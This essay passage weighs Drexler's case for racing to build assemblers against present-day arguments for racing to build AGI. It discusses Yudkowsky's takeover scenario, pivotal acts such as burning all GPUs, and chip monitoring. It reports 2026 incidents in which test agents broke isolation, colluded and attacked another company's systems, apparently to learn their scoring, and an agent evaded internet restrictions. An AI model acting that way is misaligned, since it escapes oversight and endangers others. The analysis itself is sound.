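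Such a test would not be very expensive by scientific standards. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would make the field grow significantly. One team could try to build a small block of diamond or silicon by mechanical placement, first with a hundred atoms and then a thousand, and publish every error. Another could try to make a protein or DNA machine that builds a part stiffer than itself. If errors fell quickly once the teams had proper equipment, lack of money would look like the main obstacle. If surfaces rearranged themselves in the same way in every laboratory, whatever tool the researchers used, Jones's doubts about the physics would be much more credible. Slow improvement that needed a new discovery at each stage would suggest that the main obstacle is the difficulty of the work. Running the programme in two countries, only one of which had a history of grey goo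 headlines, might also show how much the stigma mattered.

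## The same argument applied to artificial general intelligence

Drexler began his chapter on dangers in *Engines of Creation* by naming both replicating assemblers and thinking machines as basic threats to life on Earth. He expected AI systems working together to out-think whole societies. But his solution also relied on AI, in the form of automated engineers that would design active shields before the leading force lost its advantage. The writers who took up his argument had to decide which of the two technologies people should hurry to build first.

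### Building AI to escape nanotechnology

At about twenty, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky was more afraid of nanotechnology than of AI. He later became the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) described how to build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than people and redesign itself until it was more intelligent. "To avoid losing," he wrote, "we need to outrace nanotechnology."

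Yudkowsky estimated that, if nobody intervened, nanotechnology would arrive in about 2010, AI in 2020, and uploading, the copying of human minds into computers, in 2040. He reached the nanotechnology date partly by adjusting Drexler's forecast of 2015, which Wired had quoted in 1995. These dates put AI ten years behind nanotechnology, so he planned to speed up AI and finish it by 2010, or preferably 2005. In a 1999 message reproduced in the satirical post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, he gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of survival. He thought it was too risky for people to be "picky" about what kind of superhuman intelligence they got.

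Yudkowsky was open about his debt to Drexler, writing that he hoped to be "the Drexler of transhuman AI" and that he had lived with the prospect of nanotechnology since he was eleven. He also listed Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* among the arguments that had convinced him nanotechnology would lead to war. Gubrud had concluded that countries should stay out of a race for assemblers, but Yudkowsky concluded that his supporters should win a race for AI. He expected them to oppose any attempt to regulate AI and, if that failed, to evade the rules, perhaps by moving the work to Australia or China.

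The plan called for a non-profit organisation, the Singularity Institute, which began work in 2000 and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Ben Garfinkel, who studies the governance of AI, writes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that, as he understands it, the danger from nanotechnology was a substantial part of the reason the institute was founded. The plan supports his account. The institute was founded partly to speed up the development of powerful AI, though it is now known for warning against the rush to build it.

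By July 2000 Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology might arrive less abruptly. In an email titled *Re: No nanotech before AI*, he suggested that early products might cost thousands or millions of dollars per gram, with prices falling tenfold each year. At that rate, going from a million dollars a gram to a dollar a kilogram would take nine years. But he thought that even automated manufacture of plain diamond would let its owner build better fighter aircraft than anyone else's, and mass-produce nuclear weapons soon after. He also expected nanotechnology to provide computers so powerful that a crude AI might succeed on them by brute force. He worried that armies would classify these computers and keep them from his institute.

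His best argument for hurrying was that it would be safer to develop superhuman intelligence before nanotechnology. In *Re: Active shields*, an email from January 2001, he pointed out that people would have to deal with superhuman intelligence eventually. If nanotechnology came first, they would face two dangers, because a successful active shield can't build a safe AI. A benevolent superhuman intelligence that came first could deal with nanotechnology for them, leaving only one.

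Suppose that people have a probability *p* of surviving nanotechnology without help from a superhuman AI, and a probability *q* of surviving the creation of that AI. Their chance of surviving both is *p* × *q* if nanotechnology comes first and *q* if AI does, so AI first is better if *q* is the same in both cases. But *q* probably depends on how much time people have had to make the AI safe. If a hurried project has a 30 per cent chance of going well and a patient one has a 60 per cent chance, people should wait whenever *p* is above one half. Yudkowsky thought *p* was very low, and his case for haste depended on that forecast.

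### Bostrom and the case for force

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in the journal article *Existential Risks* (2002), which discussed events that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently cripple its potential. He ranked possible causes of sudden extinction roughly by probability, but offered the ranking only as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in third. A badly programmed superintelligence, meaning an AI with an enormous intellectual advantage over people, came fourth.

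Bostrom recommended developing superintelligence before nanotechnology, because a superintelligence could advise governments and would speed up research enough to shorten the dangerous gap between the first destructive replicators and the first defences. Nanotechnology would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence. He made an exception for anyone who thought uploading was the better route to superintelligence, since nanotechnology would make uploading much easier. His argument about the gap assumes that only the defenders control a superintelligence, since attackers who had one could also work faster.

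Bostrom's paper also has documented links to Drexler's circle. He presented an early version at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001, and he thanked Freitas, Gubrud, Joy and Treder for their help. When he announced the paper on the institute's website, in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he wondered whether it might become one of the institute's white papers. He used Drexler's term "active shield" and agreed that replicators would be easier to build than defences against them.

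Bostrom was much more explicit than Drexler about coercion. He imagined that a leading laboratory had just built an assembler, that other laboratories were close behind, and that designs for destructive replicators were already on the internet. He hoped most countries would agree to limit the uses of assemblers and accept thorough monitoring. This coalition would first try to persuade any country that refused, then use force or the threat of it. Bostrom argued that a country that developed the technology without adequate regulation would be committing an act of aggression, even if it had attacked nobody. The coalition should use no more force than it needed, and it might owe compensation to the country's people.

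If all his assumptions were true, the case for force would be strong. In practice, a government would have to decide whether they were true, probably from secret intelligence. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had. Bostrom warned that governments could not wait for a visible demonstration of the danger, because it might be the end of the world. But without one, the public would also find it very hard to tell a justified attack from a mistaken one.

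### Pivotal acts

By the time he wrote *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky had come to treat nanotechnology mainly as something a powerful AI would use. In his usual example, the AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins form a simple nanofactory, which builds "diamondoid bacteria" that run on sunlight and copy themselves using elements from the air. The bacteria spread around the world, hide in people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at the same moment.

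Yudkowsky mocks critics who once doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and he has been proved right about that. The later steps of his story are more doubtful, because they depend on moving from protein machines to stiffer ones, which nobody has demonstrated, and on diamond replicators that can survive in the open air. A much more intelligent designer might overcome these problems, but nobody can know that in advance. The general warning doesn't depend on nanotechnology, because Yudkowsky also mentions AIs that take over computers or manipulate people.

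His argument for acting first follows Drexler's closely:

| Step | Drexler on assemblers, 1986 | Yudkowsky on AGI, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody will build it | Every small step brings a benefit | The necessary chips are everywhere, and algorithms keep improving |
| It will spread to careless people | Rivals will develop or steal it | Two years after the first group could destroy the world, five more could |
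| Bans will fail | Inspectors can't find microscopic machines | If the powerful groups all hold back, they only delay the danger, unless progress in chips and software stops worldwide |
| The first to build it can stop the others | The leading force gains an overwhelming military advantage | A group with AGI must act while it has few or no rivals |
| It must use its lead for protection | Active shields | A "pivotal act" |

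A pivotal act, in this argument, is something done with a powerful AI that prevents anyone else from building one that destroys the world. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* argues that if AI able to do advanced science and engineering spreads widely, people will die, so anyone with a good reason to build such an AI should use it to stop others from building one.

Yudkowsky's standard example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that companies use to train AI. Nanomachines would find and destroy the chips all over the world. He says he doesn't advocate this, partly because machines working in such a complicated environment would be needlessly difficult to make safe. He uses the example to show roughly how powerful an AI would have to be to carry out a pivotal act, and to reject weaker proposals, such as using AI to improve public debate, because they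 would not stop a rival laboratory from finishing its own system a few months later.

The online discussion *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth* quotes an older list of pivotal events. Its less violent options include making some people far more intelligent and uploading human minds to run at high speed. Building nanotechnology that leads directly to one of these also counts. The victory of a hostile AI counts too, because "pivotal" originally meant only that the event settled the outcome.

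Drexler was much more hopeful than Yudkowsky, and thought that a trustworthy group had a reasonable chance of building a shield. Yudkowsky thinks that a group that tried to carry out a pivotal act would most likely kill everyone. He argues that researchers can learn from mistakes with weak systems, but that the first system strong enough for a pivotal act is also strong enough to wipe out humanity, so it must work safely the first time. He would accept an AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. *AGI Ruin* is therefore a poor text to quote in favour of a race, although a company confident in its own safety work could accept most of his premises and race anyway.

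Destroying the world's chips would also not be enough, because the factories could make more. For lasting protection, a group would have to keep watching the factories and any laboratory that might build a new one. Its single act would then become something like Drexler's permanent shield, with the same questions about who controls it. Destroying the chips would be an attack on the property of almost every government, and a government that discovered the plan would have good reason to seize the AI before anyone could use it, or to build its own first.

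The claim that only a pivotal act would be enough is another argument by elimination. Yudkowsky says nobody has found an act that is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to work, and concludes that none exists. He may be right about what a group could do alone with an AI, but governments can also act without an AI. In March 2023 he argued in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and said that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. This proposal is much closer to Bostrom's coalition than to burning chips with nanomachines.

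Yudkowsky had also seen the weakness of this reasoning in his own earlier work. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he describes realising that he could prove a course of action to be the best available and still die. That is a good reason to keep looking for alternatives even after ruling out all the known ones.

### AI exists, and people measure it

The most obvious difference between the two cases is that nobody has built an assembler, while hundreds of millions of people use AI. AI has also attracted heavy investment. In 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that capital spending by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would reach $725 billion that year, and much of that is for AI data centres.

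Researchers can also measure progress in AI, which nobody could do with assemblers. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software. It uses those times to find how long a task an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gave a figure of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. By May 2026, METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

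AI has also begun to do some of the work of improving AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic based these estimates on ratings by its own models, and it has a commercial interest in impressive results, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

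These measurements strongly support the first step of the argument, that somebody will build very capable AI if nothing stops them. They are much weaker evidence for the step that a pivotal act depends on, that one group will gain a large enough lead to overpower everyone else. An AI that completes half of a set of two-day software tasks can't disarm a country. Several companies are also close behind one another, so it seems more likely that the technology will spread than that one group will get far ahead.

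A small lead could grow if AI took over most of the research. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another when its systems make research ten times faster. In the three months before its rival reaches the same point, it would make as much progress as it used to make in thirty. Drexler's claim that a day's delay could be fatal relied on the same reasoning. But just as shortages would have slowed his replicators, AI systems doing research may run short of chips or have to wait for slow experiments. Nobody yet knows how much those limits would slow them down.

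### A machine that acts for itself

A nanofactory has no goals and makes a weapon only if somebody gives it the design, so Drexler worried mostly about who would own the machines. An AI with badly chosen goals, however, could harm people even if its owner meant well, and it could resist correction.

Unlike a nanofactory, AI agents can act on their own initiative, and they already do things that nobody asked them to do. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test would score them, not to take over the world.

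This difference weakens the case for racing, because the disaster described in *AGI Ruin* is unintended, like an accidental release of grey goo. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, building one first would be as deadly for a democracy as for a dictatorship. A careful group might still be more likely to solve the problem, but only if it has a large enough lead to take its time, which it wouldn't have in a close race.

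If a group did solve the problem, an AI that acted for itself might have one advantage over Drexler's leading force, because no human would control the weapons. In the 2001 discussion of active shields, a correspondent objected that it seemed unwise to create something more intelligent than people and give it all the weapons. Yudkowsky replied that giving them to a human would be worse, since we know what humans do with weapons. People would still have to be sure of the AI's goals before they gave it power, and to trust whoever had chosen those goals.

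### Chips can be counted

Bostrom shared Drexler's doubt that inspectors could verify a ban on assemblers. The Foresight Institute says that nuclear weapons, unlike molecular machines, are fairly easy to monitor because private citizens have no reason to trade in uranium or do anything that looks like a nuclear test. It adds that AI, like cyber attacks, lacks even the physical traces that molecular machines would leave.

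Governments could monitor the training of the most powerful AI systems, which takes tens of thousands of advanced chips in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. A handful of factories make the chips, and those factories depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory and check where they go. In this respect, AI looks more like uranium than like the biochemistry that worried Drexler. Yudkowsky writes that GPUs are everywhere, which is true of single chips but not of collections large enough to train a leading model.

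The advantage may not last, because better algorithms let people do the same work with fewer chips. If a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today and that number halves every year, it would need about 3,000 after five years and about 100 after ten. Those 100 chips would fit in one room, and inspectors could no longer rely on size to find the system. A trained model is also a computer file, so a thief who copied it once could run it on far fewer chips than its makers used to train it.

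As Yudkowsky says, a limit on training would probably delay the danger by years but not provide permanent safety. That time could be very useful if researchers spent it learning to control the systems. Drexler likewise favoured delay because it would give people time to build a defence. Governments could also extend the delay by restricting the production of new chips.

### Slowing down in 2026

The proliferation argument assumes that competitors can't stop, because anyone who does will lose. In 2026, however, several AI developers paused some of their work, at least briefly. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* in September that it had paused some training for two weeks and held its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of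 its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got round restrictions on its internet access on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, and any testing or use that let them operate tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

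These pauses disprove the strongest version of the premise, that no leading company will ever stop while its rivals continue. They also suggest that small incidents can serve as warnings. A destructive replicator might give no warning before disaster, but OpenAI's agents caused several embarrassing incidents that people survived and could study. Yudkowsky would answer that lessons from today's systems may not apply to much more capable ones, and nothing that happened in 2026 shows he is wrong.

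The pauses were short, though, and the companies chose when to begin and end them. They also stopped because their own systems or safeguards had failed, which is easier to justify to investors than stopping because of a future danger. Competition still influences what they will promise. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Under such a policy, a company in a close race would keep developing, as the proliferation argument predicts.

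Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, tried to address this problem in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. But a company can let evaluators in and keep working as fast as before. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested a few days later that the whole industry did not need to slow down, and President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

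Companies would find it easier to slow down if their governments agreed on a limit. The United States and China have at least begun to talk. On 25 September, after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The incident channel could stop one side from mistaking a runaway system for an attack. That would reduce one of the dangers Gubrud described, but it would not limit what either country builds. The next exchange is due by November.

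## What the non-arrival shows and does not show

In 1986 Drexler asked his readers to prepare for a technology that existed only on paper, as it still does forty years later. The companies and governments now discussing a slower pace for AI can already use and measure it. Some critics of today's warnings about AI treat Drexler's case as a precedent. They argue that intelligent people once predicted a machine that could end the world, that it was never built, and that the same may happen again. The strength of this precedent depends on which part of Drexler's argument failed.

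### Three claims in one argument

An argument for getting a dangerous technology first combines three claims. The arrival claim is that somebody will build the technology within a certain time unless others prevent it. The conditional danger claim is that if somebody builds it and nobody has taken special precautions, a catastrophe is likely. The action claim is that a particular response, such as racing to build the technology first, would reduce the danger enough to justify its costs and risks.

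| Claim | Assemblers, 1986 | AGI, 2026 | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Someone will build assemblers within ten to fifty years | Someone will build AGI, probably soon | Measure progress, and see whether it arrives |
| Conditional danger | Misused replicators could destroy life | AI with bad goals or bad owners could overpower everyone | Calculate, and experiment on weaker systems |
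| Action | The democracies should build assemblers first and put up active shields | A careful group should build AGI first and stop the rest | Compare it with the alternatives, including doing less |

The absence of assemblers is direct evidence against only the claim that they would arrive, and it doesn't fully settle that claim, because Drexler's longest estimate runs to 2036. It doesn't show that replicators would have been harmless, since none were built to test. Freitas's limits on how fast replicators could spread are no stronger or weaker than they were in 2000.

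Nobody has tested the action claim either, since no country raced to build assemblers and no one built an active shield. Drexler's case for a race was weak because he judged the alternatives more strictly than his own plan, and this would still be true if a laboratory had built an assembler in 1996.

Non-arrival does indirectly affect the credibility of the other two claims, because people who were badly wrong about dates deserve less trust on other matters. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology twice said "almost certainly" and was wrong both times, so its readers should examine its claims about arms races more carefully. They should still judge those claims on their merits, since a poor forecaster can be right about what a weapon would do.

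A race makes sense only if all three claims are true. It wastes money if the arrival claim is false, has no purpose if the danger claim is false, and may cause the disaster it was meant to prevent if the action claim is false. A critic therefore needs to refute only one of the claims, but has to refute it for the technology in question.

The three claims must also be about the same machine. By one count, the American government has spent a little over $45 billion on its nanotechnology programme since 2001. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, an essay by a writer with a degree in the subject, credits the field with the quantum dots in television screens and the fatty particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells. Nanotechnology in that sense arrived long ago, but this does not support Drexler's warning, because none of these products positions molecules under programmed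 control or copies itself.

The meaning of "AGI" can shift in the same way. In *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, a review of the astrophysicist Adam Becker's 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, the physicist Richard Jones recalls that ten years ago people who discussed AGI assumed it would have its own motives and some kind of consciousness. Becker found that Silicon Valley now uses a weaker definition, a machine that can do any economically productive thing a person does. A company could meet the weaker definition and announce that AGI had arrived, although many of the arguments for danger were about the stronger one.

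### How much one failed forecast should count

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much a forecaster should learn from the non-arrival of assemblers. Suppose she considers two views equally likely. On the bold view, a technology of this kind has a 70 per cent chance of arriving within forty years of being described in detail. On the cautious view, the chance is 10 per cent. Her forecast for any such technology is the average, 40 per cent.

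Forty years pass and one of these technologies has not arrived. The bold view gave that outcome a 30 per cent chance and the cautious view gave it 90 per cent, so the cautious view is now three times as likely as the bold one. Her forecast for the next technology becomes

0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 10% = 25%

The fall from 40 to 25 per cent should be taken into account, but direct evidence about the next technology can outweigh it. Suppose she then sees evidence that is 20 times likelier if the technology is coming than if it isn't. Her odds of 1 to 3 become 20 to 3, and her forecast rises to about 87 per cent. Without the disappointment over the earlier technology, it would have been 93 per cent. Evidence only twice as likely if the technology is coming would be enough to bring her back to 40 per cent.

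| What she has seen | Forecast for the next technology |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40% |
| One non-arrival | 25% |
| Three non-arrivals | 12% |
| One non-arrival and one arrival | 52% |
| One non-arrival, then the direct evidence | 87% |
| Three non-arrivals, then the direct evidence | 73% |

The fourth row matters because critics usually count only the failures. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, lists the population bomb, peak oil and other catastrophes that it says never occurred. A fair list would also include warnings that came true. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs, and the United States used two six years later. One item on the CSIS list is also doubtful. The list includes a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions, on the grounds that Covid-19 killed 7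 million in three years. That figure counts only reported deaths, and the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million extra deaths in the first two years.

A long and fair record of false alarms would still weigh more than the table suggests. The forecast in this example cannot fall below 10 per cent because neither view puts the chance lower than that. If the cautious view put it at 1 per cent, and enough false alarms had convinced her of that view, the same direct evidence would raise her forecast only to 17 per cent.

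The strength of the direct evidence therefore matters most. Drexler's best evidence in 1986 was that cells already contain molecular machines. That was a good argument that assemblers were possible, but it was almost no evidence of when they would be built, because ribosomes exist whether or not engineers are about to build assemblers. The measured growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete is much better evidence of arrival, because that growth would be surprising if AI were making no real progress.

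A sceptic could dispute that the evidence is 20 times more likely if AGI is coming than if it is not. If she expects present methods to improve quickly for a while and then stall, she would also have predicted most of what people have measured so far. She might call the evidence three times more likely, which would raise the forecast from 25 to 50 per cent. Even a high forecast would establish only that AGI is likely to arrive.

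### Acting early or waiting for a sign

Even a forecaster who thinks a dangerous technology is fairly likely may prefer to wait for a clear sign before acting. If the technology never comes, she saves the money she would have spent on acting early, but the sign may come too late.

Suppose that early action costs *C* and fully prevents a loss of *L*. The technology has a chance *p* of arriving, and if it does, there is a chance *w* that the warning comes too late. Someone who waits pays *C* if the warning comes in time and suffers *L* if it doesn't, so the average cost of waiting is

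p × [(1 − w) × C + w × L]

With more invented numbers, let early action cost 10 and the loss be 1,000. If the chance of arrival is 25 per cent and one warning in ten comes too late, waiting costs about 27 on average and early action is the better choice. The answer changes easily:

| Chance of arrival | Chance that the warning is too late | Average cost of waiting | Better choice when early action costs 10 |
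|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 27 | Act early |
| 25% | 1% | 5 | Wait |
| 5% | 10% | 5 | Wait |
| 87% | 1% | 17 | Act early |

If the technology has a 25 per cent chance of arriving, the two choices are equally good when about 3 per cent of warnings come too late. If the chance is 87 per cent, they are equally good when about 0.15 per cent do, so someone who expects the technology needs to be almost certain that the warning will come in time to justify waiting.

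The formula overstates the case for early action because it assumes that acting early always works and never does harm. That is roughly right for drafting a set of rules, which may fail but is unlikely to kill anyone. It is wrong for a race, which could lead to a war or an accident. If racing had just a 2 per cent chance of causing the same loss in this way, that would add 20 to its cost of 10, and waiting would become the better choice in the first row of the table.

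There was a good case for waiting on assemblers. The specialists Open Philanthropy consulted expected close observers to get some warning unless the work was a secret government project. Open Philanthropy listed one option as monitoring the field and supporting more research or policy work as dangerous capabilities came nearer. It also suggested that policy research might better wait until scientists agreed on whether the technology was feasible.

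Waiting for a sign requires someone to say beforehand what would count as one, and to watch for it. For assemblers, a reasonable sign would have been a molecular machine that builds a part stiffer than itself. Nobody has made one, so those who waited were right to keep waiting.

For AI, some plausible signs that the waiting should end have already appeared. In July 2026, a group of AI agents broke out of a test and attacked another company. Someone listing such signs in 2020 might well have included an event like that. People may reasonably decide that the incident was minor. But if they explain away each sign as it comes, they are no longer following a policy of waiting, because nothing would make them act.

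### Losses without limit

Some writers describe human extinction as an unlimited loss. If *L* is infinite, multiplying it by the chance of arrival and the chance of a late warning gives infinity, however small those chances are, so early action is worth any finite cost. By the same reasoning, we would need to campaign against assemblers, a machine that could switch off the Sun, and any other imagined threat that nobody can prove impossible.

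The Global Challenges Foundation's *12 Risks with infinite impact* uses the phrase "infinite impact" in earnest. Its list includes AI and an entry for unknown consequences, so someone who took the title literally would have to spend without limit against a danger nobody has identified. The foundation was only looking for ideas on how the United Nations and other institutions could handle global risks.

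Choosing a huge finite number hardly helps. Suppose someone counts all the people who might ever live and puts the loss at 10^16 lives. A policy certain to kill a million people would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in ten billion. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented event that precisely, so the assumed size of the loss would determine the conclusion regardless of the evidence.

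The best way to block this result is to count the unlimited loss on both sides. A race to build assemblers could end in extinction, and so could a war to prevent such a race. Both choices then carry an infinite expected loss, so the sensible comparison is between their chances of disaster. If a race reduced the danger from careless rivals by one percentage point but added two points of danger from accidents and war, it would be the worse choice however much was at stake. This comparison counts against Drexler's plan because he expected destructive replicators to be possible before any shield against them. It counts even more against a race for AGI if Yudkowsky is right that whoever builds AGI first will probably lose control of it.

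Supporters of pre-emption should also have to offer more than the absence of a disproof. They can describe how the machine would work in enough detail for others to find mistakes, and name early signs that people should see if the argument is right. Drexler did the first thoroughly, with atom counts and copying times, but named few early signs that anyone could check. The case for a machine that switches off the Sun fails on both counts. The argument about AI does well on both, which is one reason to take it more seriously than the argument about assemblers.

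Money and attention are limited even if the possible loss is unlimited, so an imagined danger has to compete with others that have equally high stakes. A government that wanted to reduce the chance of human extinction in 1986 could have started with the nuclear weapons it already owned. It could also have preferred reversible steps, such as guidelines, to irreversible ones, such as an invasion. These tests leave room for a modest effort to study assemblers, but the size of the possible loss is no substitute for evidence that assemblers are coming or that a particular plan would help.

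### What acting in 1986 would have cost

Since assemblers haven't come, anyone who acted on Drexler's argument would so far have paid for protection against nothing. The bill would have depended enormously on what they did:

| Option | Rough cost | What people would have to show for it |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | A few workshops and volunteers' time | Rules that nobody has yet needed |
| A small organisation watching the field | Under $1 million a year | Early notice of any real progress |
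| A research programme | About $150 million over ten years | A better idea of whether assemblers can work |
| A halt to all nanotechnology | Many useful products | Protection from machines nobody could build |
| A race between states | Tens of billions of dollars on each side, and a greater risk of war | Some useful tools, and frightened rivals |
| Preventive force | Possibly millions of lives | Control of laboratories that had no assemblers |

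The cheap options required very little money. The Foresight Institute's revenue in 2013 was $814,135, according to Open Philanthropy, and forty years at that rate comes to about $33 million. The research programme, at the size Jones thought would make the field grow significantly, would have cost about a third of 1 per cent of what the American government spent on other nanotechnology. It would have been worth having even if assemblers proved impossible, because the failures would have shown why.

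Nobody knows what a race to build assemblers would have cost, but the Strategic Defense Initiative gives some idea. The United States spent about $30 billion on this planned shield against Soviet missiles between 1984 and 1993 and never deployed it. In a race for assemblers, each side would have had to develop both the machines and a defence against them, without knowing what the other was hiding.

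Preventive force is different. Drexler rejected it, and Bostrom defended it only as a last resort. More than 100,000 civilians died in the violence that followed the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a country without nuclear weapons. In 1986 the world's nuclear powers, chiefly the United States and the Soviet Union, had about 70,000 warheads, the highest total ever. Occupying Soviet laboratories to stop an assembler that nobody was close to building could have started a nuclear war that killed more people than any war in history.

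The harm from an outright halt to research would have been harder to notice. Khushf (2004) reports in *The Ethics of Nanotechnology* that the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political thinker Francis Fukuyama joined Bill Joy in calling for a moratorium, and that the environmental ETC Group hoped research would stop altogether. A sweeping ban could have delayed the nanoparticles that later carried mRNA vaccines against Covid-19. A ban on free-range replicators alone would have done almost no harm, since nobody could make one.

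Even talking about grey goo had drawbacks. Drexler wrote in his 2004 newspaper article that the fear had hampered rational public debate and drawn attention away from research strategy and competition between states. Khushf complained that the argument about assemblers concerned a small, marginal part of the field. Only one company, Zyvex, had said it wanted to build them, while the American government was putting $774 million into nanotechnology in 2003. People who worried about runaway robots had less time for ordinary questions, such as whether the new materials were safe for workers to handle.

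The oddest harm may be in AI. Yudkowsky planned his institute partly to get superhuman AI built before nanotechnology. It probably did little to speed up AI directly, but if AI is as dangerous as he now believes, a false alarm about nanotechnology gave him a reason to rush towards AI, the worse danger.

### The 2008 survey

Some people who studied global catastrophes once considered nanotechnology at least as threatening as AI. At a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008, the organisers passed round an informal questionnaire. It asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, published the median answers, meaning that half the respondents gave a higher figure and half a lower one:

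| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| The worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| The worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Respondents' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause was 19 per cent. They thought nanotechnology weapons, which did not exist, were five times as likely to wipe out humanity as existing nuclear weapons. They also rated nanotechnology weapons ten times as dangerous as nanotechnology accidents, in line with Drexler's later view that deliberate misuse was the main problem.

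Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They don't give the number of respondents, and they left out blank answers, which would make the medians too high if some people meant a blank as zero. People who attend a conference on catastrophes are also more likely than most people to fear them, and this one's programme included Treder and Phoenix on molecular manufacturing and Yudkowsky on AI. The figures show what one group found worrying in 2008, but are poor evidence of how likely any of the disasters were.

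The questionnaire also asked for advice to policymakers. Some respondents wanted governments to avoid funding nanotechnology, AI and similar fields. Others wanted crash programmes to make sure that the technologies ended up in the right hands, which is also Drexler's argument. People who agreed on the size of a danger could still disagree completely about what to do, because the action claim doesn't follow from the arrival and danger claims.

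The non-arrival of assemblers hasn't refuted the 5 per cent figure, because the forecast runs to 2100. If the risk were spread evenly over those ninety-two years, eighteen years without a catastrophe would lower it only to about 4 per cent. Yet interest in the risk has fallen much further. *Why won't nanotech kill us all?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that runaway nanotechnology was among the most feared risks fifteen years earlier, but that hardly anyone mentions it now. A commenter replied that progress had been much slower than those who feared it expected. Another agreed, but asked whether AI might revive the danger by helping scientists overcome current obstacles.

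### Nanotechnology as a warning about AI

In *Techno-pipe dreams*, the science writer Philip Ball recalls that nanotechnology, not AI, seemed likely to bring utopia or ruin at the end of the twentieth century. He adds that Joy's alarm of 2000 sounds remarkably like what some technology leaders now say about AI. The essay's subtitle urges readers not to be "tricked again" by Silicon Valley's magical thinking.

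Jones is best placed to make this argument, because he doubted Drexler's designs when many enthusiasts expected them to succeed. At a Foresight Institute meeting in 2005, he found people confident that nanotechnology would soon end scarcity, disease and old age. Twenty years later, he sees "close to zero progress" towards Drexler's version. In *The slow road to digital matter*, he adds that the evangelists have not pushed back the date of the great transformation, because they now expect AGI to bring it about. Farrell (2025) notes in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* that Becker's book opens with Yudkowsky's hopes for perfect health and immortality.

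This is a more serious charge than getting one forecast wrong. If people still expect an imminent transformation after the technology that was supposed to cause it has failed, and move on to another technology, their confidence may come more from wanting a transformation than from either technology. Jones also borrows the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's complaint that extreme stories about the future distract from the problems new technologies are already causing.

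Jones also disputes that a lack of money explains the failure. Becker quotes J. Storrs Hall as saying that a billion dollars a year for ten years would have produced Drexler's nanotechnology. Jones replies that if this were true, Europe or the Far East would have done it, whatever American scientists thought of Drexler. His argument is strong, though governments are influenced by each other's doubts. Hall can still say that nobody has shown the designs to be impossible, and Works in Progress quotes him as insisting that they rest on standard physics. Those points defend the possibility of assemblers, but not the forecasts.

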